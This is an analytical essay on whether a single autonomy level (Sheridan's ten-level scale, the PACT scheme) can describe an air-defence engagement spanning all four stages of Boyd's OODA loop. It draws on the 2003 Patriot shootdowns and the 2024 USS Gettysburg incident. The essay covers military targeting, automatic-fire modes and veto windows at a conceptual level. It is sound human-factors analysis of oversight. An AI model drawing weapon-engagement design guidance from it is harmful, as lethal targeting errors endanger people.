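# Can one autonomy level describe a task when automation covers several steps of the OODA loop?

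## Autonomy levels, the OODA loop and the question

A level of autonomy is a position on a scale that marks how much of a function a machine performs and what control a human keeps over it. Engineers use these scales to specify and compare systems, and military writers use them to classify weapons. Most scales run from a human doing everything to a machine doing everything, with a few levels in between.

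An autonomy level is easy to assign when a machine does one thing, but harder when the task has several parts. Suppose an air-defence system detects an aircraft on radar and labels it hostile, and an officer then decides whether to fire. The system has done the observing and most of the identifying, but none of the deciding. A high level fits the first half of the task and a low level fits the second, so it is not obvious that any single level fits the whole.

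Military writers often divide such work into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the four parts of the OODA loop that the American fighter pilot John Boyd described. The question is whether a task that involves all four can have one autonomy level at a given moment or needs a level for each part. The answer depends partly on the design of the autonomy scales and partly on the loop itself, which is less orderly than its acronym suggests.

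### The ten levels

The best-known scale goes back to a report on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, for work such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. Their list of ten levels became the standard reference, and Sheridan restated it in a later book on telerobotics. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, reproduce the later wording, which comes to this:

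| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Lays out all the possible courses of action |
| 3 | Cuts them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when the human asks |
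| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own criteria call for a report |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

Proud and his co-authors were NASA engineers who had to decide how autonomous the flight management system of a future crewed spacecraft should be. They noticed that the list covers two subjects. Levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, and levels 5 to 9 concern how the decision is carried out. Levels 1 and 10 are the end points for both.

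If that reading is right, the list has almost nothing on sensing and interpretation. Levels 7 to 9 deal with information, but only about what the machine has already done. No level specifies who watches the sky or who works out what a radar return is. Suppose that at two air-defence posts, the machine recommends an engagement and launches when the officer approves. The officer at the first post has the radar picture, the flight path and a camera image, and has spent some minutes forming a view. The officer at the second has only a red symbol on a screen. Both posts are at level 5, although the second officer has far fewer means of catching a wrong label.

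The task in the opening example is also hard to assign a level because the machine labelled the aircraft but did not propose shooting it. Strictly read, a label is not a course of action, so the computer has offered no options and the task is at level 1. But a hostile label on an air-defence screen may well work as a recommendation, which suggests level 4. If a fire-control computer launches the missile on the officer's word, level 5 looks right. Three people could agree on the facts and still pick three different levels. This happens because each level builds on the one before, so machine execution always comes with a machine recommendation. The list has no level for a task in which a machine interprets the situation, a human chooses a response unaided, and a machine executes it.

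Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the scale on different grounds. It has only one dimension, so every gain in automation must count as a loss of human control. He objects likewise to the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers adopted for self-driving cars. He cites Sheridan's own remark, from 2000, that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. He also quotes a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, said that levels of autonomy had been unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development. Shneiderman proposes measuring human control and automation on separate axes, so that a device can be high on both. The air-defence example might well rate high on both, which seems fair, but the two axes still would not show that the machine identifies the aircraft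 and the officer chooses what to do about it.

### Boyd's loop and Boyd's sketch

Boyd (1927–1997) flew fighters for the US Air Force, rose to colonel and later advised the Pentagon. In his scheme, observing means taking in information, orienting means making sense of it, deciding means picking a course of action, and acting means carrying it out. In the popular version, the four steps form a circle, and the side that completes it faster wins.

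Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s but did not write down what it meant. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing a plain sequence of steps in 1989. He did not draw the loop until his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates the drawing to June 1995, and the copy that the NASA engineers reproduce is dated January 1996. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, argues that this sketch is the key to Boyd's whole view of conflict and that it looks very little like the circle.

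Orientation is by far the largest part of the sketch. It holds cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that tie these together. Boyd wrote beneath the sketch that orientation shapes observation, decision and action, and that feedback shapes orientation in turn. He labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test".

The OODA loop includes feedback from decision and action to observation, so a decision need not lead to an action. Proud and colleagues note that it can instead prompt new analysis or a request for new observations. For example, an officer who distrusts a "hostile" label and orders another radar sweep has made a decision that affects the observe stage.

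The other is what Boyd called implicit guidance and control. Arrows lead from orientation directly to observation and to action, bypassing the decision. Richards holds that most actions in a conflict should take this route, without written or spoken instructions, and that the circle cannot represent it because every turn includes an explicit decision. The NASA engineers understood the same arrows more mechanically, as a process that runs in the background, such as the guidance software that keeps flying a spacecraft by its programmed commands until a human or an autonomous manager intervenes. Their flight manager would go through a complete loop only when something had gone wrong or looked likely to.

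On either understanding, the shortcut makes the decide stage hard to grade. If a machine classifies an aircraft and the classification triggers the launch, one can say either that the machine decided or that there was no decision to grade. The same difficulty arises with a human officer trained to fire on a red symbol, who may go straight from the machine's orientation to pressing the button. On paper, the officer holds the decide stage. But a diagram of who may press what doesn't show how much the officer decides, because that depends on training and the time available.

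Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, argued that the circular OODA loop doesn't fit how quickly armies react. Planning a divisional operation takes at least 12 hours and executing it takes about 24, so a division's loop would last 36 hours or more. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr pointed out that armies observe, orient and act continuously, and decide only occasionally. He concluded that there is no OODA loop. Richards accepts that this refutes the circle, but not Boyd, who never drew one. Both agree that the stages overlap in time, which is the useful point for autonomy levels.

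### Four functions beside four stages

Human factors research separately arrived at a similar division. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. This model is the main refinement of Sheridan's earlier list. Automation in each class ranges from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can have a different level in each.

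| OODA stage | Function in the 2000 model | In the air-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information acquisition | Radar detects the aircraft and follows it |
| Orient | Information analysis | The machine works out what the aircraft is and labels it |
| Decide | Decision and action selection | The officer chooses to fire or to hold |
| Act | Action implementation | The launcher fires |

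The NASA engineers noticed the resemblance while sorting spacecraft functions, which fell into monitoring, analysing, deciding and acting. They saw that these groups matched the 2000 model, looked for other four-part schemes and found Boyd's. They used Boyd's names for their own scale, which has eight levels at each stage, because his scheme included feedback and implicit control.

The two models match closely at the first and last steps and less closely in the middle. The NASA engineers summarize information analysis as processing data and making predictions. Boyd's orientation also includes experience and culture, which have no obvious counterpart in a radar processor. A machine could therefore do all of the information analysis in an engagement while a human still did some of the orienting, for instance by remembering that a delayed airliner was due on that route. Someone grading the machine's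 share would put it at the top level for information analysis and somewhat lower for orientation.

Even the boundary between the first two stages varies by source. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) places image recognition under observing, and inferring an object's function from its form under orienting. By that division, software that matches a silhouette to a type of aircraft is observing, and software that labels the aircraft "hostile" is orienting. In the 2000 model, acquisition covers sensing and monitoring, so matching silhouettes probably belongs under analysis. The same matching program would then raise the automation level of the first stage by Daniels's division, but of the second stage in the 2000 model.

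The models also had different purposes. Boyd wanted to understand how one side in a fight makes the other collapse. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. They judged the choice first by its effects on human performance, then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a decision or action would be. The NASA engineers contrast the models differently, saying that Boyd described how a human decides and the 2000 model describes how a computer does. That contrast may be too neat, because Jamieson and Skraaning count models of types and levels among those based on human information processing. They also agree with Kaber, the researcher they are answering, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. If so, four separate levels could describe a design accurately and still be a poor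 guide to what happens when a crew uses it.

### Task, stage and moment

A task is a piece of work with one goal, and it may include several stages, each of which is one of the four parts of the OODA loop. Determining whether an aircraft is hostile and engaging it if it is counts as one task, because every step from the radar sweep to the launch serves the same purpose. A whole air campaign is too broad to be one task. Daniels doubts that Boyd's loop carries over from a duel between two pilots to large operations, where many people work through their own loops at different speeds and depend on one another. Nobody should expect one autonomy level to describe such an operation, but it is reasonable to ask whether one level can describe a single engagement.

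The instantaneous level is a system's autonomy level at a given moment, as opposed to the highest level it can reach or its average over a mission. If a missile battery can fire by itself but its crew has set it to wait for approval, its highest level is well above its instantaneous level. Two people who give the battery different levels may only be describing it at different times.

At any single moment, the machine may have a different share of each of the loop's four stages. The radar goes on tracking the aircraft while the officer decides, as Storr's description of overlapping activities would suggest, so the level can be high for the radar's work and low for the officer's decision at the same time. Even if the stages took strict turns, a level of autonomy would still describe an arrangement, including who will do what at steps nobody has reached yet. The officer's power to refuse, for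 example, is part of the arrangement before any aircraft appears.

### One level or four

The first answer is that the whole task still has one level. Policy writing often assumes this. The American Security Project, a think tank in Washington, uses the OODA loop to sort systems into three categories according to whether a human is in the loop, on it or out of it. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses drone imagery and passes suspected targets to human decision-makers, counts as in the loop. The Phalanx ship-defence gun in its autonomous mode counts as on the loop, because it selects targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires, but a human may step in. Such labels are short, they rank systems, and they address what most people want to know, which is whether a human can stop the weapon. The claim to test is that such a label can describe the whole task at a given moment without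 misleading anyone about the machine's part in it.

The second answer is that each stage needs its own level. This gives a stage profile, which lists four levels in the order observe, orient, decide, act. The model of 2000 allows for this, and different levels of automation across the stages seem to be usual in current forces. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) describes what machines now contribute at each stage. Satellites, drones and radar supply data in real time, and AI helps to fuse the data and find patterns in them. At the decide stage, machines still mostly provide decision aids, with partial automation where time is short. Missile defence and similar systems already carry out the act stage semi-automatically at high speed.

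A profile keeps those differences separate, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If one system automates more of the orienting and another automates more of the acting, neither is clearly more autonomous, and ranking them requires a further rule. The profile also depends on the boundary between observing and orienting, which is unsettled.

The two air-defence posts show what evidence would help answer the question. A single level for the whole task is not enough if two arrangements share it but differ in something that matters, such as whether the officer could have caught a wrong label. The case for a profile, which gives each stage its own level, is weaker if those levels nearly always rise and fall together, or if one stage matters so much that knowing the other three levels would not change what anyone does.

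## What combat identification aids do at each stage

Combat identification means establishing what a detected object is, and whose it is, well enough to decide whether to engage it. Crews have several aids that each cover a different part of this job. Some can only confirm that an object is friendly. Others identify the type of object from its shape, and others apply stored rules to label it hostile. Matching each aid to an OODA stage requires a more detailed breakdown than the loop itself provides, and the armed forces already have one.

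### From detection to assessment

American forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In military language the sequence is a "kill chain", because a break at any link stops the attack. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, split the six steps into 28 functions and set an OODA stage beside each. They wanted to match AI methods to functions, but their list works just as well as an account of one engagement. For a ship that meets an unknown aircraft, a shortened version looks like this:

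| Step | What happens | OODA stage |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor detects something | Observe |
| Fix | The crew and its computers locate the object, classify it, identify it and pass the information on | Observe |
| Track | They follow it, judge how urgent it is, check for friendly forces nearby and confirm that it is a valid target | Orient |
| Target | They list ways to attack, rank the threats, work out the time available, check the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire) and choose | Decide |
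| Engage | Someone gives the order, the weapon flies, and the crew confirms the hit or orders another attack | Act |
| Assess | The crew judges the result | Act |

The steps overlap in time, as Boyd's stages do. The list has a separate function under "find" for detecting damage after a shot.

The third column is open to argument. Johnson and colleagues put classifying and identifying under observe, so the core of combat identification is over before orienting starts. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and other Army air and missile defence systems, divides an engagement in much the same way. He puts establishing what an object is and whose it is under observe, and establishing whether it is hostile under orient. He also has the crew apply the rules of engagement while orienting, whereas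 the naval list puts that check under decide. So the boundary between observing and orienting is no more settled here than it was between Daniels's division and the 2000 model.

A single stage can also mix human and machine work. In the naval list, the decide stage includes choosing an attack and checking the rules, which an officer may well do, and keeping the track up to date, which a radar computer can do throughout. Anyone who gives this stage one level has to ignore the radar's part or average it in. Ignoring it seems right, since a current track doesn't settle whether to fire, but that is a judgement about which function matters most, and it can't be made from the stage names alone.

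In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, the longer student report behind the list, Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021) argued that the whole OODA loop runs inside every function, so no function belongs to one stage. Identification can seem to work this way, since a crew may decide and act just to find out what an aircraft is, as when it sends up a fighter to look. But if the loop repeats inside each of 28 functions, a full description would need 112 levels, too many to use. The four stages remain workable if they refer to the engagement as a whole and "decide" means only the decision to engage.

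Time largely determines how many of the functions people can perform. An earlier team at the same school, whose work Burns and colleagues summarise, used 17 functions and three air-defence scenarios. The team assumed that people did everything by hand against a slow threat, which left almost 59 minutes, and that everything was automated against a fast one, which left 1.5 minutes. The team divided the time evenly, so each function got about three and a half minutes in the slow scenario and five seconds in the fast one. In the middle scenario, which left 9.7 minutes, the team divided the work between people and automation according to how risky each function seemed. Every simulated defence in that scenario failed until the team automated more of the functions, after which every one succeeded. Against the fast threat, full automation succeeded 83.5% of the time. The team studied time rather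 than decision quality, so these results show why designers automate identification but not how often the automatic label is right.

### Four kinds of aid

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator on the ground or in the air sends a signal, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft returns a code. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the inquiry into one of the Patriot shootdowns, describes five IFF modes that can work together or alone. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, which is an unencrypted code, while Mode 4 is encrypted.

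Despite their name, identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can't identify a foe. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend. A missing reply means "unknown", because the target could be an enemy, a friend whose transponder has failed, or a friend whose code the interrogator lacks. A person or another machine then has to complete the identification.

A missing transponder reply is especially weak evidence that a track is hostile when most of the aircraft in the sky are friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's record in Iraq for the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If 1% of those sorties had flown with a dead transponder, there would have been 410 friendly flights and nine missiles without a reply, so about 98% of the tracks that didn't reply would have been friendly. Speed and course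 would help a good deal in telling the aircraft from the missiles. But the board found that the Mode 4 equipment had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises.

In friendly-position tracking, vehicles, ships and aircraft report their positions over a data network without being queried, and a display shows them on a map. This corresponds to checking how close friendly forces are, which the naval list places under orient. Besides helping a crew identify a target, the map shows who else a shot would endanger. However, reports go stale, links break, and some units carry no equipment, so when part of the map is empty, as when a transponder is silent, the crew still has to find out what is there. In Iraq the shared picture was limited. The Defense Science Board found that the air-defence forces lacked both the links and the means of matching tracks from different sensors, which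 could leave a Patriot battery largely on its own.

A crew can also recognise a friendly aircraft by its behaviour, if it keeps to an agreed corridor, height and speed. Burns and colleagues call this procedural identification. It fails when a damaged aircraft has to leave the corridor, or when a battery has no record of the corridor.

Recognition software identifies an object's type, such as a particular model of fighter, by comparing a camera image or radar return with examples or stored signatures. It can go wrong when the image is poor, two types look alike, or the object matches nothing in the library. Even when the type is correct, the operator still has to work out whose aircraft it is, since Russia and Ukraine, for example, both fly the Su-27. The operator may also have no good way to check the type. Burns and colleagues scored AI methods for kill-chain work and gave neural networks,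 the usual tool for image recognition, their lowest mark wherever the output had to come with an explanation.

Rule-based classification combines the other evidence. In air defence, it compares a track's speed, height, course and IFF response with set criteria and assigns a label. People can apply such rules too. Burns and colleagues reproduce a decision tree that helps watch personnel work through an unknown track, and list seven possible labels: pending, unknown, neutral, assumed friend, friend, suspect and hostile. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have built-in automatic identification.

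At this stage, an "unknown" can become an "enemy". According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. Each criterion may be reasonable, but a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder can still meet them all. Narrower criteria would catch fewer friendly aircraft but miss more enemies. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they can't handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. The operator has to notice the ambiguous case, using knowledge the computer doesn't have, such as which aircraft are due back at a nearby base.

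### Four arrangements

Crews combine these aids with weapons in many ways, and four simplified cases cover much of the range. In all four, detecting and following an object counts as observing. Establishing what it is, whose it is and whether it is hostile counts as orienting.

| Case | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The operator finds an object and queries it | The aid answers "friend" or "unknown"; the operator works out the rest | The operator chooses | The operator fires |
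| B | The machine gathers tracks | The machine prioritises and labels the tracks and shows the results | The human chooses | The machine fires once the human approves |
| C | As in B | As in B | The machine ranks the targets and gives its reasons; the human may veto within a preset time | The machine fires unless the human has vetoed |
| D | The human finds the object | The human identifies it | The human selects it as the target | The weapon homes on it with no further human input |

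Case A could be a gunner with a missile launcher and an interrogator. The interrogator contributes one fact, and only when the gunner asks for it. Case D could be a soldier who picks out a tank by eye and fires a "fire and forget" missile. The weapon has no part in choosing the target, but the soldier can't call the missile back after launch.

Patriot's two operating modes come close to cases B and C. In semi-automatic mode, as in case B, the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, as in case C, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a campaign group's report, names Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx gun among existing weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Case C helps the operator more than Patriot did, because the machine explains its ranking.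 Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence the engagement.

Ranking is also close to the boundary between orient and decide. In the naval list, sorting tracks and judging their urgency belong to orient, while prioritising targets belongs to decide. A screen that puts the most dangerous track at the top partly does both. So in case B the machine may have a small share in the decision even though the human makes the choice, and any rating of the case at the decide stage has to allow for that.

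"Human in the loop" could describe cases A, B and D, because a human chooses the target in all three. But in B the human may know only what the machine has displayed about the target, while in D the human has done all the identifying and the machine only has to hit the chosen target.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's mission in Iraq in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, though its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's signals. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its designated areas, with eight successes and one probable success. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

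The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, one of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. It began to descend from almost 18,000 feet, and its flight path then met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and an IFF query got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

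The RAF Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published, listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may have given no warning of it. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes that could have provided a second check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friend with a broken transponder.

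The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article, gives three minutes for the longer interval from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. Waiting might have saved the aircraft, because the computer would probably have reclassified the track as its path changed. The crew had nevertheless followed the rules of engagement, which the Board faulted for failing to protect friendly aircraft.

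One of the Board's eight factors, "autonomous Patriot battery operation", refers to a battery working without its own links to headquarters, not to machine autonomy. That isolation made the crew depend more on the computer's label, since they had little else to compare it with.

Short accounts of the event differ on what misidentified the aircraft. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the US military's media service, reports US Central Command's conclusion that the transponder's failure caused the missile system to misidentify the aircraft. Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the RAF findings to Parliament, told members that the Patriot battery had misidentified it. A battery includes the crew and the computer, so his wording doesn't distinguish the computer's classification from the crew's decision to believe it.

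Even the crew's role in firing is uncertain. According to the Ministry's summary, the crew launched the missile, which would make the engagement case B. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode and writes that units "remained" in that mode after the first, which suggests case C. The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". The difference may not have mattered much that night, because approving a shot and failing to veto it are nearly the same for a crew that has a minute to decide, has permission to fire and has learned to trust the label.

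On the Ministry's account, people made the decision to launch, so "human in the loop" accurately describes the Tornado engagement. But the label would not show that the computer had supplied the identification and that the crew had almost no means of checking it. None of the eight factors concerned the missile's flight. The broad criteria, the dead transponder, the missing codes and the missing links all affected what the crew knew, while the rules, doctrine and training affected what they did about it.

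"Too much autonomy" is also a poor label. SpaceNews used it to sum up the Defense Science Board's criticism of Patriot, though it also mentioned the poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. The board wanted operators to have more control, but giving more control to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would not have repaired the transponder or loaded the codes. With the same information on its screen, the crew might well have fired anyway.

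The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his carrier on 2 April. Official and unofficial accounts differ on almost every stage of what happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of the human factors, writes that radar interference had produced a false missile track. He says the crew fired at that track and probably never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

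After the Tornado incident, commanders had tried to add a human check by keeping launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, and the first available one fired. Hawley believes that the director only wanted to prepare and had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which quotes the investigation, reports instead that the staff had to launch quickly and ordered the battery to launch status for that purpose.

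If Hawley is right, one order from the director changed the instantaneous level at the decide stage. When the launchers went from standby to ready, the system no longer needed a human to act before it could shoot, and a human had to intervene to stop it. The order moved the battery from something like case B to case C, though the director may have thought it was still in B. The system was in automatic mode throughout, so an inquiry that recorded only the mode would miss the change.

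The act stage was also unusual. The Patriot interceptor used its own seeker as it approached the target's expected position. In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there and found the F/A-18. The interceptor would then have made the final choice of what to hit, much like the weapon in case D, except that no human had selected the aircraft first. An operator could in principle have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement, but Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted.

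After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve each shot. This moved the decision to people outside the battery but didn't change how the system classified tracks. Hawley thinks it also made the weapon nearly useless against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask for approval. The Army later taught its trainees to question the system's classifications, which is a change at the orient stage.

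The US Navy judged a more recent decision to fire more harshly than the RAF Board judged the Patriot crew's. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Militarnyi, a Ukrainian news site, reported that the ship's IFF and other identification equipment also had faults. The RAF Board had found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado followed their rules, and it criticized the rules, the training and the computer's criteria. "Human in the loop" would describe both decisions, although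 the captain should have decided differently with what he had and the Patriot crew mainly needed better information.

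## Giving the whole task one level at a given moment

The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 is a good argument for giving a task one level. According to Hawley, the officer who readied the launchers didn't realise that the batteries, already in automatic mode, could then fire without him. Each setting was simple, but their combined effect was easy to miss. If the whole engagement had been given a single level, his order would have changed it from "waits for a human" to "fires unless a human stops it". A warning on his screen about that change might have kept him from giving the order.

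A crew under pressure can remember one level, set it with one switch and check it at a glance. A seven-country NATO group on the human factors of uncrewed vehicles considered it critical that users know how the automation works and which mode it is in (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006, *Two Chapters of Technical Report*). *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, argues that no amount of training can make up for displays that hide what the automation is doing and what the human controls. Neither source shows that a display should have one number rather than four, but four are harder to keep track of. If each of the four stages can have any of six levels, one task has 1,296 possible combinations. Designers would never build most of these, but a pilot with ten tasks would still have 40 settings to watch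 instead of ten.

### The six PACT levels

The best-developed scheme of this kind is PACT ("pilot authorisation and control of tasks"). Robert Taylor and his colleagues developed it for the Cognitive Cockpit, a British Ministry of Defence project on computer assistance for fast-jet pilots. It has a fully manual level, a fully automatic one and four assisted levels between them. The levels' names resemble the terms armies use when one unit supports another.

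| PACT level | Relationship | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Under command | Nothing on its own | Everything |
| Assisted 1 | At call | Advises when the pilot asks | Decides and acts |
| Assisted 2 | Advisory | Advises without waiting for a request | Accepts or rejects the advice, and acts |
| Assisted 3 | In support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
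| Assisted 4 | Direct support | Acts on its own advice unless the pilot revokes the action | May revoke the action |
| Automatic | Automatic | Performs the task | May interrupt |

PACT is shorter than Sheridan's list mainly because it has one automatic level, while Sheridan has four that differ in how much the computer reports. PACT's assisted levels 3 and 4 correspond closely to Sheridan's levels 5 and 6, where the computer waits for approval or allows time for a veto. PACT has no counterpart to Sheridan's level 10, where the computer ignores the human, because the pilot can interrupt even at PACT's automatic level.

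This follows from the scheme's purpose. Draper and colleagues describe PACT as a set of contracts. In each contract, the operator hands responsibility for a task to the computer within agreed limits but keeps authority over it. The computer may therefore do nearly all the work on a task without gaining the right to change the contract's terms.

### The division of labour inside a level

A PACT level describes more than the decision itself. To show this, Taylor used the decision ladder, a diagram the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised to study how people run complex industrial plants. One side of the ladder goes up from an alert, through observation, to an understanding of the situation. At the top, the operator weighs the possible outcomes against the goal. The other side goes down through the choice of a task and a procedure to carrying it out. Rasmussen also included shortcuts across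 the ladder, because an expert who recognises a situation may go straight to a familiar procedure. Boyd's implicit guidance bypasses the decision in a similar way.

Taylor drew ladders for assisted levels 2 and 3, with some of the steps belonging to the pilot and others to the computer. In terms of the OODA loop, the two levels divide the work like this:

| Stage | Assisted 2 (advisory) | Assisted 3 (in support) |
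|---|---|---|
| Observe | The computer gathers what it needs to give advice; the pilot may look as well | The same |
| Orient | The computer assesses the situation; the pilot judges whether the advice suits it | The same |
| Decide | The computer proposes and the pilot accepts or rejects | The computer proposes and the pilot accepts and authorises |
| Act | The pilot carries out the action | The computer carries out the action |

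The two levels differ mainly in the last row. Anyone who knows that a task is at assisted level 3 therefore knows something about all four stages, so a single level works as shorthand for a whole stage profile. This is a strong reply to the complaint that one number leaves out most of the loop. If every arrangement in use matched one of the six contracts, a trained pilot would learn nothing new from a separate list of the four stages.

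However, the contracts fix the last two rows of the table much more firmly than the first two. A computer can't advise without information and an assessment of it, so it must do some of the observing and orienting. But the contract doesn't specify how much the pilot can see without the computer. The two air-defence posts described at the start would both be at assisted level 3, even though one officer has a camera image and the other has only a red symbol.

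The NATO group seems to have recognised this gap. It concluded that a human must make the final decision to engage a target, which would allow assisted level 3 but probably not level 4, where the computer can fire if nobody objects in time. The group reached this conclusion because some enemies hide among civilians and use deception, so a machine has great difficulty telling them from civilians. That is a problem with orienting, and a human who approves a wrong label doesn't solve it. Although the group endorsed PACT, it didn't rely on a limit on the level alone. It separately recommended that operators be able to assess the situation for themselves and see the reasons for any automated classification.

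### Changing the level during a mission

In Taylor's timeline of a mission, each task has one level at any moment, and that level can change as the mission goes on. On a strike mission, for example, the pilot might have navigation on automatic during the outward flight, take it back to assisted level 2 near the target, and return it to automatic on the way home. The defensive systems, meanwhile, might go from assisted level 3 to level 4 when the aircraft comes within range of enemy missiles, because the pilot would have no time to approve each response.

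The timeline makes the claim for a single level more precise. Each task has one contract at a given second, and the pilot or an investigator can look up what it was. Navigation and defence can have different levels, and nobody has to average the levels for the outward flight and the attack.

The pilot may set a contract during planning or change it in flight, and may also agree in advance to rules under which the computer changes it. The Cognitive Cockpit researchers considered an extreme example, a "safety net" that would take over the flying from a disoriented pilot until the pilot could resume control. Such rules are useful just when the pilot is least able to choose a level. But they also let the level change without the pilot doing anything, which weakens the argument that one level is easy to remember. The pilot would have to remember the rules too, or rely on the display.

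Changing the level during a task is also risky. Draper and colleagues treat the transfer of control over an uncrewed vehicle from one operator to another as one of the most complex and dangerous parts of a flight. They want the new operator to understand the situation at least as well as the previous one. The same standard would make sense when a task passes from a computer to a person. If a crew switches an engagement from automatic to commanded with ten seconds left, it takes command knowing no more about the target than it did before the switch.

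The Pilot's Associate, an earlier American programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US Air Force ran from 1986 to 1992, faced the same design problem. Its software assessed the outside situation, monitored the aircraft's own systems, planned the mission and worked out tactics, so it had a part in most of the loop. Its modes ranged from an adviser to an associate that could act within limits the pilot had approved. The designers also required that controlling the associate take less effort than it saved, which is a good reason to keep the number of settings small. PACT's levels are more exact than those roles. A pilot may not know from the name "associate" whether the software will wait for permission, while assisted levels 3 and 4 differ on that point.

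### Authority granted and authority exercised

A single level at a given moment makes sense only if it describes authority granted, which is what each party may do under the current arrangement. Authority exercised is what each party is actually doing. During an engagement at assisted level 3, the computer may be tracking an aircraft by itself while an officer reads its advice. A moment later, the officer approves the shot and the computer fires. A level based on authority exercised would change several times within a minute, even though the arrangement stayed the same.

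The distinction also explains why people disagree about engagements like the Tornado shootdown. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second has the authority to decide but hardly uses it. When an officer lets a veto window (the time in which a human can stop the machine's next action) run out, the autonomy level is the same whether the officer checked the target carefully and agreed with the machine or was looking at another screen.

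A third quantity is capability, the highest level the machine can reach. It is usually also the highest level an operator can sensibly grant.

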